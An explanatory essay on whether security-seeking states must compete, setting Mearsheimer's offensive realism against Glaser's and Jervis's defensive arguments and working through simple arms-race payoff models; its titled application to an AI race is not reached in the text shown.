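# Must Security-Seeking States Compete? Offensive Realism, Defensive Realism and the Case for an AI Race

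## The question and the terms it turns on

Realism is a school of thought in international politics that explains what states do mainly by their power and their need for safety. Since the 1990s, realists have disagreed about whether two states must arm against each other even if each wants only to be safe and neither wants the other's land. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, argues that they must. Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, argues that it depends on military conditions and on what the two states know of each other's motives. The recent claim that rivalry over artificial intelligence leaves governments no choice but to race raises the same question.

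### Anarchy and the security dilemma

The problem starts with anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. An anarchic world can stay calm and orderly for decades, but a state with a violent neighbour has no police to call. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) concluded that a cooperative policy that works well if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not, even when every state would like to keep things as they are.

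Under anarchy, a state's safety depends on its relative power, which is its strength compared with that of its rivals. If two neighbours both double their armies, neither gains relative power, despite spending a great deal.

A security seeker is a state that wants to keep what it has and would not expand if it were safe, whereas what Glaser calls a greedy state would expand anyway. Because a state may never be safe, its conduct alone is a poor guide to which kind it is. A state that wants only safety may still seize land to protect its supplies or its borders. This is part of how Jervis explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. He also quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found some new territory that Britain had to guard to protect "the gateways of India", and that the gateways kept getting further from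 India.

A security dilemma exists when steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where someone who fears burglars can bar the windows or move to a better district without threatening anyone but burglars. States have few such measures. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the two navies were not comparable, because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans knew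 that the British fleet could take their colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, whether or not Britain intended it to.

Both camps accept this definition of the security dilemma. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, an essay on Glaser's work, states it in nearly the same terms as Jervis. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gives the dilemma more importance, arguing that without it, rational states that wanted only security would never compete, race or fight. He adds that uncertainty about motives is an essential part of the dilemma. If Britain and Germany had each known that the other would never attack, neither would have had much reason to count the other's battleships.

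### Waltz, Mearsheimer and Glaser

Earlier realists had a simpler explanation of rivalry. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the decades after 1945, believed that states had a will to power, which left little room for the case of two contented states. Kenneth Waltz made that case central in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). His theory is structural, meaning that it explains the pattern of international politics by the situation states are in, without considering their inner drives. In an interview in *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer (2006) says the theory makes two assumptions, that the system is anarchic and that states seek to survive. Waltz inferred that anarchy encourages some aggression but not much, because the other great powers will gang up on a state that overreaches and crush it. States should therefore want what he called an "appropriate" amount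 of power and no more.

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer kept Waltz's structural approach but dropped the idea that states restrain their pursuit of power. His theory, offensive realism, holds that anarchy drives great powers to gain as much relative power as they can. Mearsheimer says Waltz's picture did not match how he saw states behaving, and he wanted a structural explanation of why it is rational for them to pursue hegemony, or dominance over every rival in their region. His theory rests on five assumptions rather than Waltz's two, and one of the five is that states can never be certain of one another's intentions. According to *The Best Defense*, a contemporary review in The National Interest, defensive realists think a state struggles for power until it feels reasonably secure, while offensive realists think it continues until it has something like hegemony.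 Glenn Snyder, reviewing the book in *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), called it a major theoretical advance but did not think it fully justified its pessimism.

Glaser had already argued the opposite. In "Realists as Optimists: Cooperation as Self-Help" (1994/95), he argues that a state that looks after only itself may do so best by cooperating. His book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) extends the argument into "a theory of what states should do to achieve their goals". The right strategy depends on what states know about each other and on military conditions such as the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of taking territory or disarming a rival with the cost of preventing it. His work belongs to defensive realism, a family of theories which hold that states under anarchy often do better by showing restraint.

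The two views lead to different policies, and Glaser gives China as the example. Offensive realists would have the United States slow China's economic growth and prolong its military inferiority, including in nuclear weapons. Defensive realists call for more cautious policies, such as limits on American missile defenses.

Mearsheimer and Glaser disagree about what security-seeking states should do, even though Mearsheimer sets out to explain how great powers behave and Glaser to advise them. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers are rational, and he accepts that any strategically foolish act by a state counts against his theory. So when he says that security seekers compete, he also means that they are right to. Glaser denies that they are right to compete in many of the situations they face.

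### What "must compete" can mean

To compete, in this debate, is to seek an advantage in relative power, and it need not involve war. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, his latest restatement, calls great power competition endemic to the modern system. As a summary of the article in India's World notes, he counts nine wars between great powers in the era before 1945 and none fought directly between the United States and the Soviet Union, though their competition was intense. With that settled, the sentence "security seekers must compete" can still carry any of these claims:

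1. Security seekers sometimes do compete with each other.
2. Competing is sometimes a security seeker's best choice.
3. Competing is always a security seeker's best choice.

Nobody in the debate denies that security seekers sometimes compete. They could do so by mistake, and Glaser allows that states misperceive their situation and pursue policies that serve them badly. He also accepts that competing is sometimes their best option. He describes realism as an attempt to find the international conditions under which competitive policies serve major powers best, which would be pointless if no such conditions existed. He and Mearsheimer disagree only about whether security seekers must always compete. Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes, who tested the dispute in a laboratory, report in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) that offensive realists think a rational state must act as if it were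 certain of its rivals' hostility, however unlikely that hostility may be.

"Always" here describes what is rational for states to do, even if they sometimes act otherwise. Mearsheimer grants that his theory faces anomalies, as he thinks every theory does, and claims only that there is abundant evidence that states relentlessly pursue power.

The three claims need different support. A long list of arms races between security-seeking states would show that such races happen, but not whether any of them was wise. One realistic set of conditions under which restraint serves a security seeker better is enough to refute the claim that competing is always best. Someone who tells a particular government that it has no choice but to compete can rely on that claim, and would then need to prove nothing more about the case. Otherwise, they have to show that the conditions that make competing best are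 present in this case, which is an argument Glaser could accept.

### A game with four outcomes

A small game makes the disagreement precise. Two states each choose between restraint and arming without seeing the other's choice. Yoder and Haynes assign numbers to the outcomes, following a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. They call the security seeker "benign" and the greedy state "hostile."

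| Outcome for the state | If it is a security seeker | If it is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It arms alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It shows restraint while the rival arms | −1 | −1 |

A security seeker does best when neither side arms, because it is safe without paying for weapons. If it alone arms, it is also safe, but it has bought weapons it has no use for. It does worse if both arm, because both then bear the cost and danger of an arms race. Its worst outcome is to be unarmed when the other side arms.

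This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a poorer meal, and the others get nothing. A security seeker's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 2 and arming is worth 1. If the rival arms, restraint is worth −1 and arming is worth 0. So when both players are security seekers, the game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both show restraint, and in the other, both arm.

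Jervis explains how hunters can end up with the worse outcome. A hunter may keep his post only if he expects the others to keep theirs, and he can doubt this without thinking ill of them. Another hunter might misunderstand the situation, lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or mistrust some other member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect him to leave. Kydd sets the bad outcome aside for players who trust each other enough, because they would be unlikely to settle on it when a better one is open to both. That seems fair for two players who know what game they are in, but it is less reassuring for governments that do not.

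The outcome worth 2 is also easy to overlook. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent the money for nothing. The army therefore favored building. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build, which, as Jervis remarks, strongly biased the analysis. In the table's terms, the army compared only 1, 0 and −1, and without the 2 it could hardly have reached a different conclusion.

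Unlike a security seeker, a greedy state would rather exploit a restrained rival, for a payoff of 2, than share in mutual restraint, for 1. Being caught without arms is as bad for it as for a security seeker. It therefore has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is better whatever the rival does. If the rival shows restraint, arming yields 2 rather than 1, and if the rival arms, it yields 0 rather than −1. In a single play, two greedy states will both arm, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. Jervis notes that cooperation can become worthwhile again if the game repeats indefinitely. A greedy state will also arm against a security seeker, whose best reply is to arm too, so mutual arming is the only equilibrium.

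If a security seeker knew which kind of rival it had, its problem would mostly go away. It would arm against a greedy state and try restraint with another security seeker. Usually it does not know, so it must weigh the chance of gaining 2 against the risk of −1. The sizes of the numbers then matter as well as their order. Jervis thinks fear of the worst outcome is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions.

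The game assumes that a security seeker prefers mutual restraint to arming alone, but an offensive realist has some reason to question this ranking. Jervis himself observes that minds change, new leaders come to power, and a government cannot bind its successors. A state that worries about who will govern its neighbour in twenty years may see a military lead as insurance and prefer it to mutual restraint that could end at any time. It would then have the same preferences as the greedy state in the table, even though it had no wish to expand, and it would arm regardless of what it believed about its rival's present aims. The counterargument is that a lead alarms the neighbour and may not last.

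The claim that security seekers must always compete could therefore be true for either of two reasons. The first is that safety under anarchy makes a lead worth more than mutual restraint. The second is that mutual restraint is worth more, but a state can never be sure enough of its rival to risk the −1.

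## How Mearsheimer derives competition from anarchy

In his 2026 article, Mearsheimer writes, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete." He deduces this from five assumptions in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, so a reader can check whether each step follows.

### The five assumptions

The political scientist Norbert Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, sets out the assumptions from the book before he criticizes them:

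1. The international system is anarchic.
2. Great powers all have some ability to attack and harm each other.
3. No state can ever be sure of another state's intentions, and in particular of what it plans to do with its forces.
4. Survival is the first goal of great powers, because a state that does not survive cannot pursue any other goal.
5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings, consider how other states will respond to them, and care about the long term as well as the present.

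None of these assumptions implies that any state wants to attack another. Snyder thinks Waltz and most other realists would find little fault with them, and he is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer reach such different conclusions from assumptions they could share.

In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) counts a state as surviving only if it keeps its territory, population and resources, and still decides its own domestic and foreign policy. A great power that lost a province to a rival would not count as surviving, even if its government and most of its land were untouched.

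The Wilson Center's summary of a talk Mearsheimer gave on *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* lists three consequences of the assumptions: states fear each other, know they must rely on themselves, and conclude that they are safest as the most powerful state in their region.

In his Athens lecture *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) traces states' fear of one another to two dangers. A neighbour may turn out to have both a strong army and hostile aims, as Germany did after it rearmed in the 1930s. And a state threatened by such a neighbour can call for help, but "there's nobody at the other end", so it must help itself. Allies may come to its aid, but Mearsheimer regards most alliances as temporary.

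The third consequence is that a state will want to be strong, because it has to look after itself and a strong state is harder to attack than a weak one. Mearsheimer's example is China, which fell behind in the nineteenth century. The Chinese still call the hundred years that followed the century of national humiliation.

This explains why a state would want a good deal of power, but not why it would want as much as it can get. In Snyder's account, Mearsheimer rejects Waltz's idea of an "appropriate" amount of power because nobody can estimate it, and because a margin that is enough today may be too small later. He concludes that a great power does best to "achieve hegemony now". Snyder describes the extra power as a surplus to cover uncertainty, miscalculation and surprises.

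Arash Pashakhanlou argues in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2013) that the theory does not logically generate the brutish world it predicts. One difficulty is that Mearsheimer is inconsistent about which of his assumptions produce the fear. In Athens he said that the world turns nasty when all five are combined, but the two dangers he then described involve only anarchy, offensive capability and uncertainty. Those three conditions hold between Canada and the United States, yet Slenzok remarks that Canadians know, even if without certainty, that the Americans are not about to overrun them. So the three do not produce much fear by themselves. The theory needs a further assumption, either about how likely an attack is or about how much weight a state gives to an unlikely one.

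### Regional hegemony and the weighing of costs

Mearsheimer defines a hegemon as the only great power in its system. He thinks no state can realistically become a global hegemon, because it would have to project military force across oceans, often to several places at once. He calls this obstacle the stopping power of water. Snyder notes that Mearsheimer allows one exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Without that superiority, a state can at most hope to dominate its own region.

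Only the United States has managed this in modern times. It has oceans to its east and west and much weaker neighbours to its north and south. Mearsheimer adds that a regional hegemon also tries to stop any other great power from dominating another region. A state with nothing to fear near home can send its forces elsewhere, as the United States does in East Asia. Americans do not want a dominant China to be free to do the same in the Western Hemisphere. He thinks China would be out of its mind not to try to dominate East Asia. On his account, the two aims conflict even if neither government is greedy.

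Mearsheimer's great powers are calculating, though, and Snyder thinks the theory's qualifications make it look less radical. States expand only when an opportunity arises and the benefits clearly exceed the risks and costs. When a rival blocks them, they wait for a "more propitious moment". In a 1990 article, Mearsheimer wrote that hegemony is rare because the costs of expansion usually overtake the benefits before a state achieves domination. In his 2025 article, he calls wars between great powers unlikely because industry and nationalism have made war so deadly, and especially unlikely between states whose nuclear arsenals could survive a first strike. He also accepts that rivals cooperate when it does not endanger them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

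Slenzok objects that Mearsheimer confuses having hegemony with seeking it. A hegemon may well be safer than any other state, but the attempt to become one can be ruinous, and Slenzok counts four failures among the five attempts that Mearsheimer discusses. A state that puts survival first should weigh those odds. Mearsheimer can fairly answer that his states do weigh them and hold back when the odds are poor. But this answer brings him closer to the defensive realists, because how hard a state should compete then depends on its circumstances.

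It also shows states acting on uncertain judgements about how others will behave, which the rest of Mearsheimer's argument seems to rule out. A government does this when it decides not to attack because it expects its neighbours to unite against it. It is unclear why the same government could not also act on an uncertain judgement about whether a neighbour is dangerous.

Snyder also objects that the security dilemma concerns states that are content with what they have, whereas Mearsheimer's great powers seek territory, which means taking something from a neighbour rather than just preparing for a possible war. They also recognize their own motives in what others do. If every great power is looking for a chance to expand, and each correctly believes this of the rest, then their fears are accurate and there is little dilemma left. Defenders of the theory can't use this to argue against restraint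 without assuming what the argument was supposed to prove, that all great powers behave this way. Two security seekers who both expect the worst may well end up in the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt, but that doesn't show that the good one was unavailable.

### From uncertainty to the worst case

Mearsheimer's argument depends on the step he takes after his third assumption, that states can never be sure of each other's intentions. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption. He then concludes, in a passage of the book that Slenzok quotes, that states worried about their survival "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". In Athens he put it a little more softly, saying that one tends to assume the worst if one cannot know.

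He supports the step with his experience as a young officer in American Air Force intelligence. He found that his colleagues were very good at measuring Soviet capabilities, because missiles, aircraft and armored divisions can be seen and counted. They never agreed about Soviet intentions, which are in people's heads and can change overnight. He infers that states will look at what a rival could do and give little weight to what it says it wants.

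The story shows that intentions are hard to read, but not that one should assume they are hostile. Shiping Tang, a critic whom Slenzok cites, calls the worst-case rule Mearsheimer's sixth assumption because it does not follow from the other five. Slenzok agrees and argues that even if a rival's plans were completely unknowable, anarchy would justify assuming the worst no more than assuming anything else.

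Stephen Brooks identified the problem in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), four years before Mearsheimer's book appeared. He distinguishes states that respond to the mere possibility of attack from states that respond to its probability. An attack is always possible under anarchy, but defenses are expensive, and a rational government might keep them near the minimum when an attack is improbable. Brooks uses the term "neorealists" for Waltz and his followers, among whom he counts Mearsheimer. In their theory, a rational state always guards against attack, even when one is improbable.

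Neorealists assume that a rational state will reason from the worst case, and Brooks finds three reasons for this view in their work. War can kill on a huge scale and may even destroy the state. A state can't be certain of others' intentions, which may be benign one day and malign the next. And a state's own military precautions are the only reliable protection it has. Brooks accepts that these considerations give some reason for caution, but he denies that they compel a rational state to reason from the worst case.

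The two ways of reasoning lead to different choices when a state must trade safety against wealth. A state that reasons from possibility should refuse any economic gain that makes military defeat even slightly more likely, while one that reasons from probability may accept a small danger if the gain is large enough. Brooks points out that governments have done both. North Korea put its army far ahead of its economy, while Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s put their economies first. Britain was at war with Germany by 1939, which an offensive realist could cite as evidence against reasoning from probability. But the probability of war was high in that case, which is a reason to judge probabilities better rather than to ignore them.

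Brooks leaves open whether worst-case reasoning is a useful approximation of how governments decide, but he insists that the neorealist explanation rests mainly on this assumption rather than on anarchy. He also suspects that neorealists have brought human nature back into a theory that was meant to do without it, by assuming that leaders are unusually afraid where Morgenthau assumed that they hungered for power.

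Slenzok, following Tang, says that defensive realists make no worst-case assumption, but Brooks finds that assumption in Waltz. If Brooks is right, the assumption is not enough to produce Mearsheimer's conclusion, because Waltz's states also assume the worst, yet stop building up strength once they have enough to balance against it.

Snyder thinks Mearsheimer's states keep seeking power because Mearsheimer assumes, without saying so, that they value security much more than Waltz's states do. Snyder treats security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some reasonable period. Each addition to a state's power raises that probability slightly, but uses money the state could have spent on other things. Waltz would expect each addition to be worth less than the one before, until the state has better uses for its money. Mearsheimer seems to think the opposite,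 since he argues that a state with a marked advantage over its rivals will behave more aggressively. Snyder finds it ironic that two theorists who explain state behavior by the international system differ most over how much security states want.

Slenzok goes further and argues that the theory works only if states give survival an absolute value, so that no other gain could make up for even the smallest loss of safety. Mearsheimer's argument that survival comes first because every other goal requires it does not show that survival has absolute value. People need health for nearly everything they want to do, yet they still weigh a little more health against a little more of something else. Slenzok thinks rational governments weigh tanks against schools in the same way, particularly in countries like the United States, Russia and China, which have very little reason to fear invasion.

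Another of his objections seems too strong. He says that Mearsheimer faces a dilemma. If states cannot know each other's preferences, rational strategy is impossible, because strategy involves thinking about how others will respond. If they can, a peaceful state can make its attitude known. But preferences may be only partly knowable. A government might know enough about its rival to predict that it will answer a new missile with a missile, without knowing whether it would attack if it got the chance. The five assumptions do not settle whether peaceful states can in fact make themselves understood.

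### How large the loss has to be

The best defense of worst-case reasoning is that a mistake about a rival's intentions could be fatal, which does not require intentions to be unknowable. A state that does nothing may invite a rival to exploit it, and the harm would be far greater than the burden of taking precautions. Snyder remarks that Mearsheimer could have used an argument of this kind in the book but did not. Mearsheimer comes close to making it in the 2025 article, where he observes that people worry incessantly about political violence even when it is improbable, because the consequences would be so horrible. He gives the possibility of a devastating war a similar role in relations between great powers.

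Terrible outcomes deserve weight out of proportion to their likelihood. How much precaution a small danger justifies depends on how bad the outcome would be and on what one gives up to avoid it. A person who worries about car accidents, for example, wears a seat belt but usually keeps driving. The game with four outcomes can make this tradeoff exact.

Keep the security seeker's payoffs of 2 for mutual restraint, 1 for arming alone and 0 for mutual arming, but replace the −1 for being exploited with −L, where L is the size of that loss. Let t stand for trust, the probability the state gives to its rival being a security seeker too. Suppose that a security-seeking rival returns restraint and that a greedy one always arms. The state can then expect

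- from restraint, 2t − L(1 − t);
- from arming, 1 × t + 0 × (1 − t), which is simply t.

Restraint is the better choice when 2t − L(1 − t) is greater than t. Subtracting t from both sides gives t > L(1 − t), which rearranges to

t > L/(1 + L).

| Loss from being exploited (L) | Trust must exceed | Chance of a greedy rival must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

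L is measured in units of the advantage of mutual restraint over arming alone, which is 2 − 1 = 1. So L = 99 describes a state for which being exploited is 99 times as bad as mutual restraint is good.

A government that is 95 percent sure its rival only wants to be safe is still uncertain, as Mearsheimer says it must be. It should show restraint if L is 9 and arm if L is 99. Its uncertainty is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone cannot make arming rational. Unless L is infinite, some degree of trust short of certainty is enough for restraint. An infinite L is the absolute value that Slenzok thinks the theory requires states to place on survival. A state that valued survival in that way would also have to consider whether competing might destroy it, and the game so far does not include that danger when both states arm.

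These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured L for a real state. It may be very large in some disputes. A small country that a rival could conquer in a week might reasonably put it at 99 or more. But Mearsheimer's broad definition of survival makes it difficult to claim that L is always enormous. If losing any territory counts as a failure to survive, threats to survival are common, but many are far less serious than what happened to Germany and Japan in 1945. If only destruction counts, L is enormous, but the danger is much rarer, and it is remote for a country like the United States, which Mearsheimer calls the most secure great power in history. An argument exaggerates the danger if it assumes that threats are as common as the broad definition implies and as severe as the narrow one implies.

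This calculation overstates the case for restraint because it assumes that a security-seeking rival will always return it, when such a rival may have doubts of its own. If the rival returns restraint nine times in ten, a government that is 95 percent sure it faces a security seeker should expect restraint with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is below the 0.9 it needs when L is 9, so it should arm after all. Fear that the other side is afraid can therefore make competition rational at levels of trust that would otherwise be enough to avoid it.

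A defender of Mearsheimer could also reject the calculation because nobody can put a number on t. Slenzok notes that Mearsheimer and his co-author Sebastian Rosato rely on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. A state without any odds to go on might compare the worst result of each choice. That is 0 for arming and −L for restraint, so the state would arm even if L were tiny. This is the only version of the argument in which uncertainty alone is enough to make a state arm. But the same rule would have a state arm against every neighbour, however friendly, to avoid losses that hardly matter. Mearsheimer's own states do not follow it when they decide whether to attack, since they weigh likely gains against likely losses. Slenzok also points out that people who cannot calculate odds still make useful guesses,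 as investors and employers do all the time. Diplomats can base theirs on a rival's past behavior, its current policies and what their intelligence services tell them.

### Intentions can change later

The other half of the reply is that a government might be right about its rival today and wrong about it in ten years. Mearsheimer recalls that in 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan, and that within five years it was on Japan's side against China. In the same period, the Soviet Union went from ally to enemy and West Germany from enemy to ally. In a debate, he once asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser, what China's intentions would be in twenty or thirty years, and added that Brzezinski could not even say who would be in charge there.

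This also answers whether a security seeker might prefer a military lead to mutual restraint, which the game left open. A state that wants only to be safe has no use for a lead except as protection against a rival that is or might become hostile. The lead's value therefore again depends on how likely hostility is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose a rival is certainly a security seeker now but has a 1 percent chance each year of turning greedy. The chance that it is still a security seeker after ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. After twenty years it is about 0.82. With L at 9, a state that had to choose a single policy for the next twenty years should arm, even against a rival that is peaceful today. This is a serious argument that doesn't require assuming the worst about any state.

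However, states seldom have to make a permanent choice. A state that shows restraint this year can start to arm when its rival's conduct changes, so the period that matters is the time it would need to notice and catch up. If that takes three years, the relevant chance is about 0.97, which is enough for restraint when L is 9 but not when L is 99. Slenzok adds, again following Tang, that Mearsheimer's states look far ahead when they prepare for conflict but hardly at all when they consider cooperating. If a state considers the danger it faces over twenty years, it should also consider what it would save by not arming over the same period.

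Rosato (2026) defends a position close to Mearsheimer's in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*. He finds that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it "almost invariably" makes them compete. If he is right about how states behave, that is good evidence that leaders take these dangers seriously. It is weaker evidence that they are right to, because a government that overestimates L, or the time it would need to catch up, will compete just as hard as one whose high estimates are correct. Both quantities depend on the weapons and geography of the particular rivalry.

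## How Glaser makes competition depend on conditions

Glaser begins from assumptions close to Mearsheimer's. In an article for GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, he assumes that the international system is anarchic and each state acts rationally, as if it were one person with a clear national interest. He admits that real states are not like this, but the simplification lets him work out how the international system alone would lead a rational state to act. He concludes that the system "does not, as a general rule, fuel competition between major powers".

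### Motives, material conditions and information

In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser says a state should consider its own motives, the material conditions that determine what its armed forces can do, and its information, especially about its rival's motives.

Motives matter because a greedy state has reason to run risks that a security seeker in the same position would refuse. Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that greed and insecurity are separate reasons to expand, and a state may have both. He describes a security seeker as giving security clear priority, but not the absolute value that Slenzok finds in Mearsheimer's theory, so L, the loss from being exploited, is finite.

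The most familiar material condition is power, meaning the resources a state can turn into military force. A state much richer than its rival is more likely to win an arms race, so it has more reason to start one. But Glaser calls it a "grave mistake" to look at power alone, because some states are much harder to attack than others. An ocean helps the defender, and so does a nuclear arsenal that can retaliate, even against a far wealthier enemy. The offense-defense balance covers these differences. A weak state can be safe next to a strong one if defending is cheap enough. Another material condition is distinguishability, meaning whether states can tell forces for defense from forces for attack.

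Glaser departs furthest from Mearsheimer on information. He accepts that a state is usually uncertain about its rival's motives, but argues that it still knows something about them and can distinguish between states. The United States worries much more about the prospect of a nuclear Iran than about Britain's existing arsenal, because it is confident that Britain is a security seeker. During the Cold War, American hawks and doves could have agreed on the number of Soviet missiles and still recommended opposite policies, because they disagreed about Soviet motives. Hawks believed that the Soviet Union was greedy and favored stronger American forces to deter it, while doves believed that it was mostly insecure and favored calming its fears.

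The years after the Cold War offer a partial test. The United States had more power than any state in modern history, yet the other major powers did not form an alliance against it. William Wohlforth, another political scientist, argued that the American lead was so large that resistance was hopeless. Glaser thinks this explanation is incomplete. A much more unified Europe would have had the resources to match the United States, and would probably have used them if it had thought the Americans meant to control it, but European governments did not think so. China was less sure of American aims and was building up its forces, though not on a massive scale. Mearsheimer could answer that the Atlantic protected Europe whatever the Americans intended. Even so, the relaxed attitude of America's allies is hard to explain without considering their beliefs about American motives.

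The three groups correspond to different parts of the game. Motives determine how a state ranks the four outcomes, in particular whether it prefers mutual restraint to arming alone. Material conditions determine how bad the bad outcomes are. Information determines t, the probability that the rival is a security seeker. A state that is right to arm at a given value of t could be wrong to arm at that same value if its borders were easier to defend.

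### Restraint as a form of self-help

Mearsheimer infers from the need for self-help that a state should try to be stronger than its rivals. In "Realists as Optimists", Glaser replied that restraint can be self-help too. His later essay lists three means that a rational state should consider: building up its forces to gain an advantage, limiting them to avoid the dangers of the security dilemma, and creating international institutions that make cooperation safer. A state helps itself when it signs an arms control treaty because it expects the treaty to make it safer. Its rival will keep the treaty for the same reason, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.

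Arguments for competing tend to leave out its risks, one of which is that a state can lose an arms race. Suppose two equal neighbours are both reasonably safe, and one of them considers a race. It might get ahead, but it might also fall behind if the other turns out to have more money or better engineers. Getting ahead would add only a little to its safety, while falling behind could be a disaster, so a cautious state may well prefer to stay equal. But the rival could cheat on an agreement to stay equal, so the state has to compare the two risks. Inspection makes cheating less dangerous by providing a warning. Jervis adds that states can break one large deal into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and each side can see whether the other has kept its word before going further.

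An arms race also risks making the rival more dangerous. A security seeker that has fallen behind may look for allies, seize a buffer zone, or attack before its position gets worse. It may also conclude from the buildup that its opponent is a greedy state. The winner would then be stronger but would face a rival with more reason to fight.

Glaser noticed a gap in Jervis's argument. If a state arms and its rival matches it, the state loses the safety it had briefly gained. It is then less safe than it was right after its buildup, but not necessarily less safe than before the race began. The two could be back where they started, with less money. For the race to leave them less safe than before, something else must change as well. For example, the new weapons might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or each side might come to think worse of the other. Drawing on Kydd's work, Glaser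 points out that even rational states can come to think worse of each other. If the rival thinks the state may already have felt secure, the new weapons are evidence of greed, even if the state bought them out of fear.

Glaser also rejects worst-case assumptions about a rival's motives. In an earlier book, Jervis had observed that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls this a logical mistake. If a rival would be equally likely to build new tanks whatever its motives, the tanks provide no new information about those motives, and the state should not change its view. He also thinks assuming the worst is a bad precaution, because it ignores the danger of adopting policies that are too provocative.

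### Adding the cost of mutual arming to the game

The game has so far treated mutual arming as harmless, since it gave that outcome a value of 0. Jervis thinks the price of the weapons is the smaller part of what a state pays for reacting quickly and severely to a rival's arms. The larger part is the cooperation it gives up and the added danger of needless arms races and wars. Let D stand for the cost of mutual competition, so that a state gets −D when both sides arm. The other payoffs stay the same, and so do the assumptions about how each kind of rival behaves. The state can then expect

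- from restraint, 2t − L(1 − t);
- from arming, t − D(1 − t).

Restraint is better when 2t − L(1 − t) > t − D(1 − t). Moving the terms with t to one side gives t > (L − D)(1 − t), and therefore, for L greater than D,

t > (L − D)/(1 + L − D).

| Cost of mutual arming (D) | Trust must exceed, if L = 9 | Trust must exceed, if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

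Suppose a government is 85 percent sure its rival is a security seeker, and the loss from being caught unprepared, L, is 9. It should arm if the loss from mutual arming, D, is 0, but show restraint if D is 5. For a given level of confidence in the rival, the right choice depends on the gap between L and D. This works against Glaser when L is very large. With L at 99, raising D from 0 to 8 lowers the confidence needed for restraint only from 0.990 to 0.989. The harm from racing should therefore barely affect the decision of a state that one mistake could wipe out, unless the race itself could be nearly as destructive.

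The formula also overstates the payoff from arming, because it assumes a state can arm alone against a security seeker and get a payoff of 1 without the other side ever responding. In a real rivalry, the neighbour would probably see the buildup and copy it. Arming would then bring −D against either kind of rival, and restraint would be better whenever t exceeds (L − D)/(2 + L). With L at 9 and D at 5, that threshold is 4/11, or about 0.36, rather than 0.80. The true threshold for most rivalries is presumably somewhere in between, since some buildups stay secret for a while.

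If D is larger than L, a security seeker should show restraint even when it is certain that its rival is greedy, because being exploited is less bad than mutual competition. But a greedy rival that knows this can arm, make demands and expect the other side to give way. Jervis notes that when both players rank mutual arming last, the game can turn into Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. The harm a conflict would do then discourages fighting, but it also lets a state use the threat of conflict as blackmail.

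### Jervis's four worlds

L and D depend partly on weapons and geography. In 1978 Jervis reduced these to two questions: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state can defend itself with forces of little use for attack.

By an offensive advantage he means that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. He separates two aspects of this, the first being how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it takes 50 cents and one state adds $100 million to its forces, the other can restore its safety with $50 million. The first state then needs $25 million to respond, and the additions keep shrinking until the race stops at about $200 million in total. If it takes $1.50, the second state must answer the same $100 million with $150 million, the first must then add $225 million,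 and the race continues until one of them runs out of money or starts a war.

The second aspect is whether a state gains an advantage by striking first with its existing forces. If it does, a crisis between two frightened states can become a war that neither wanted. Even Bismarck, who compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war was inevitable would let the enemy choose when it began. When the defense has the advantage, attacking early wastes troops, and a state that fears war does better to prepare to defend itself.

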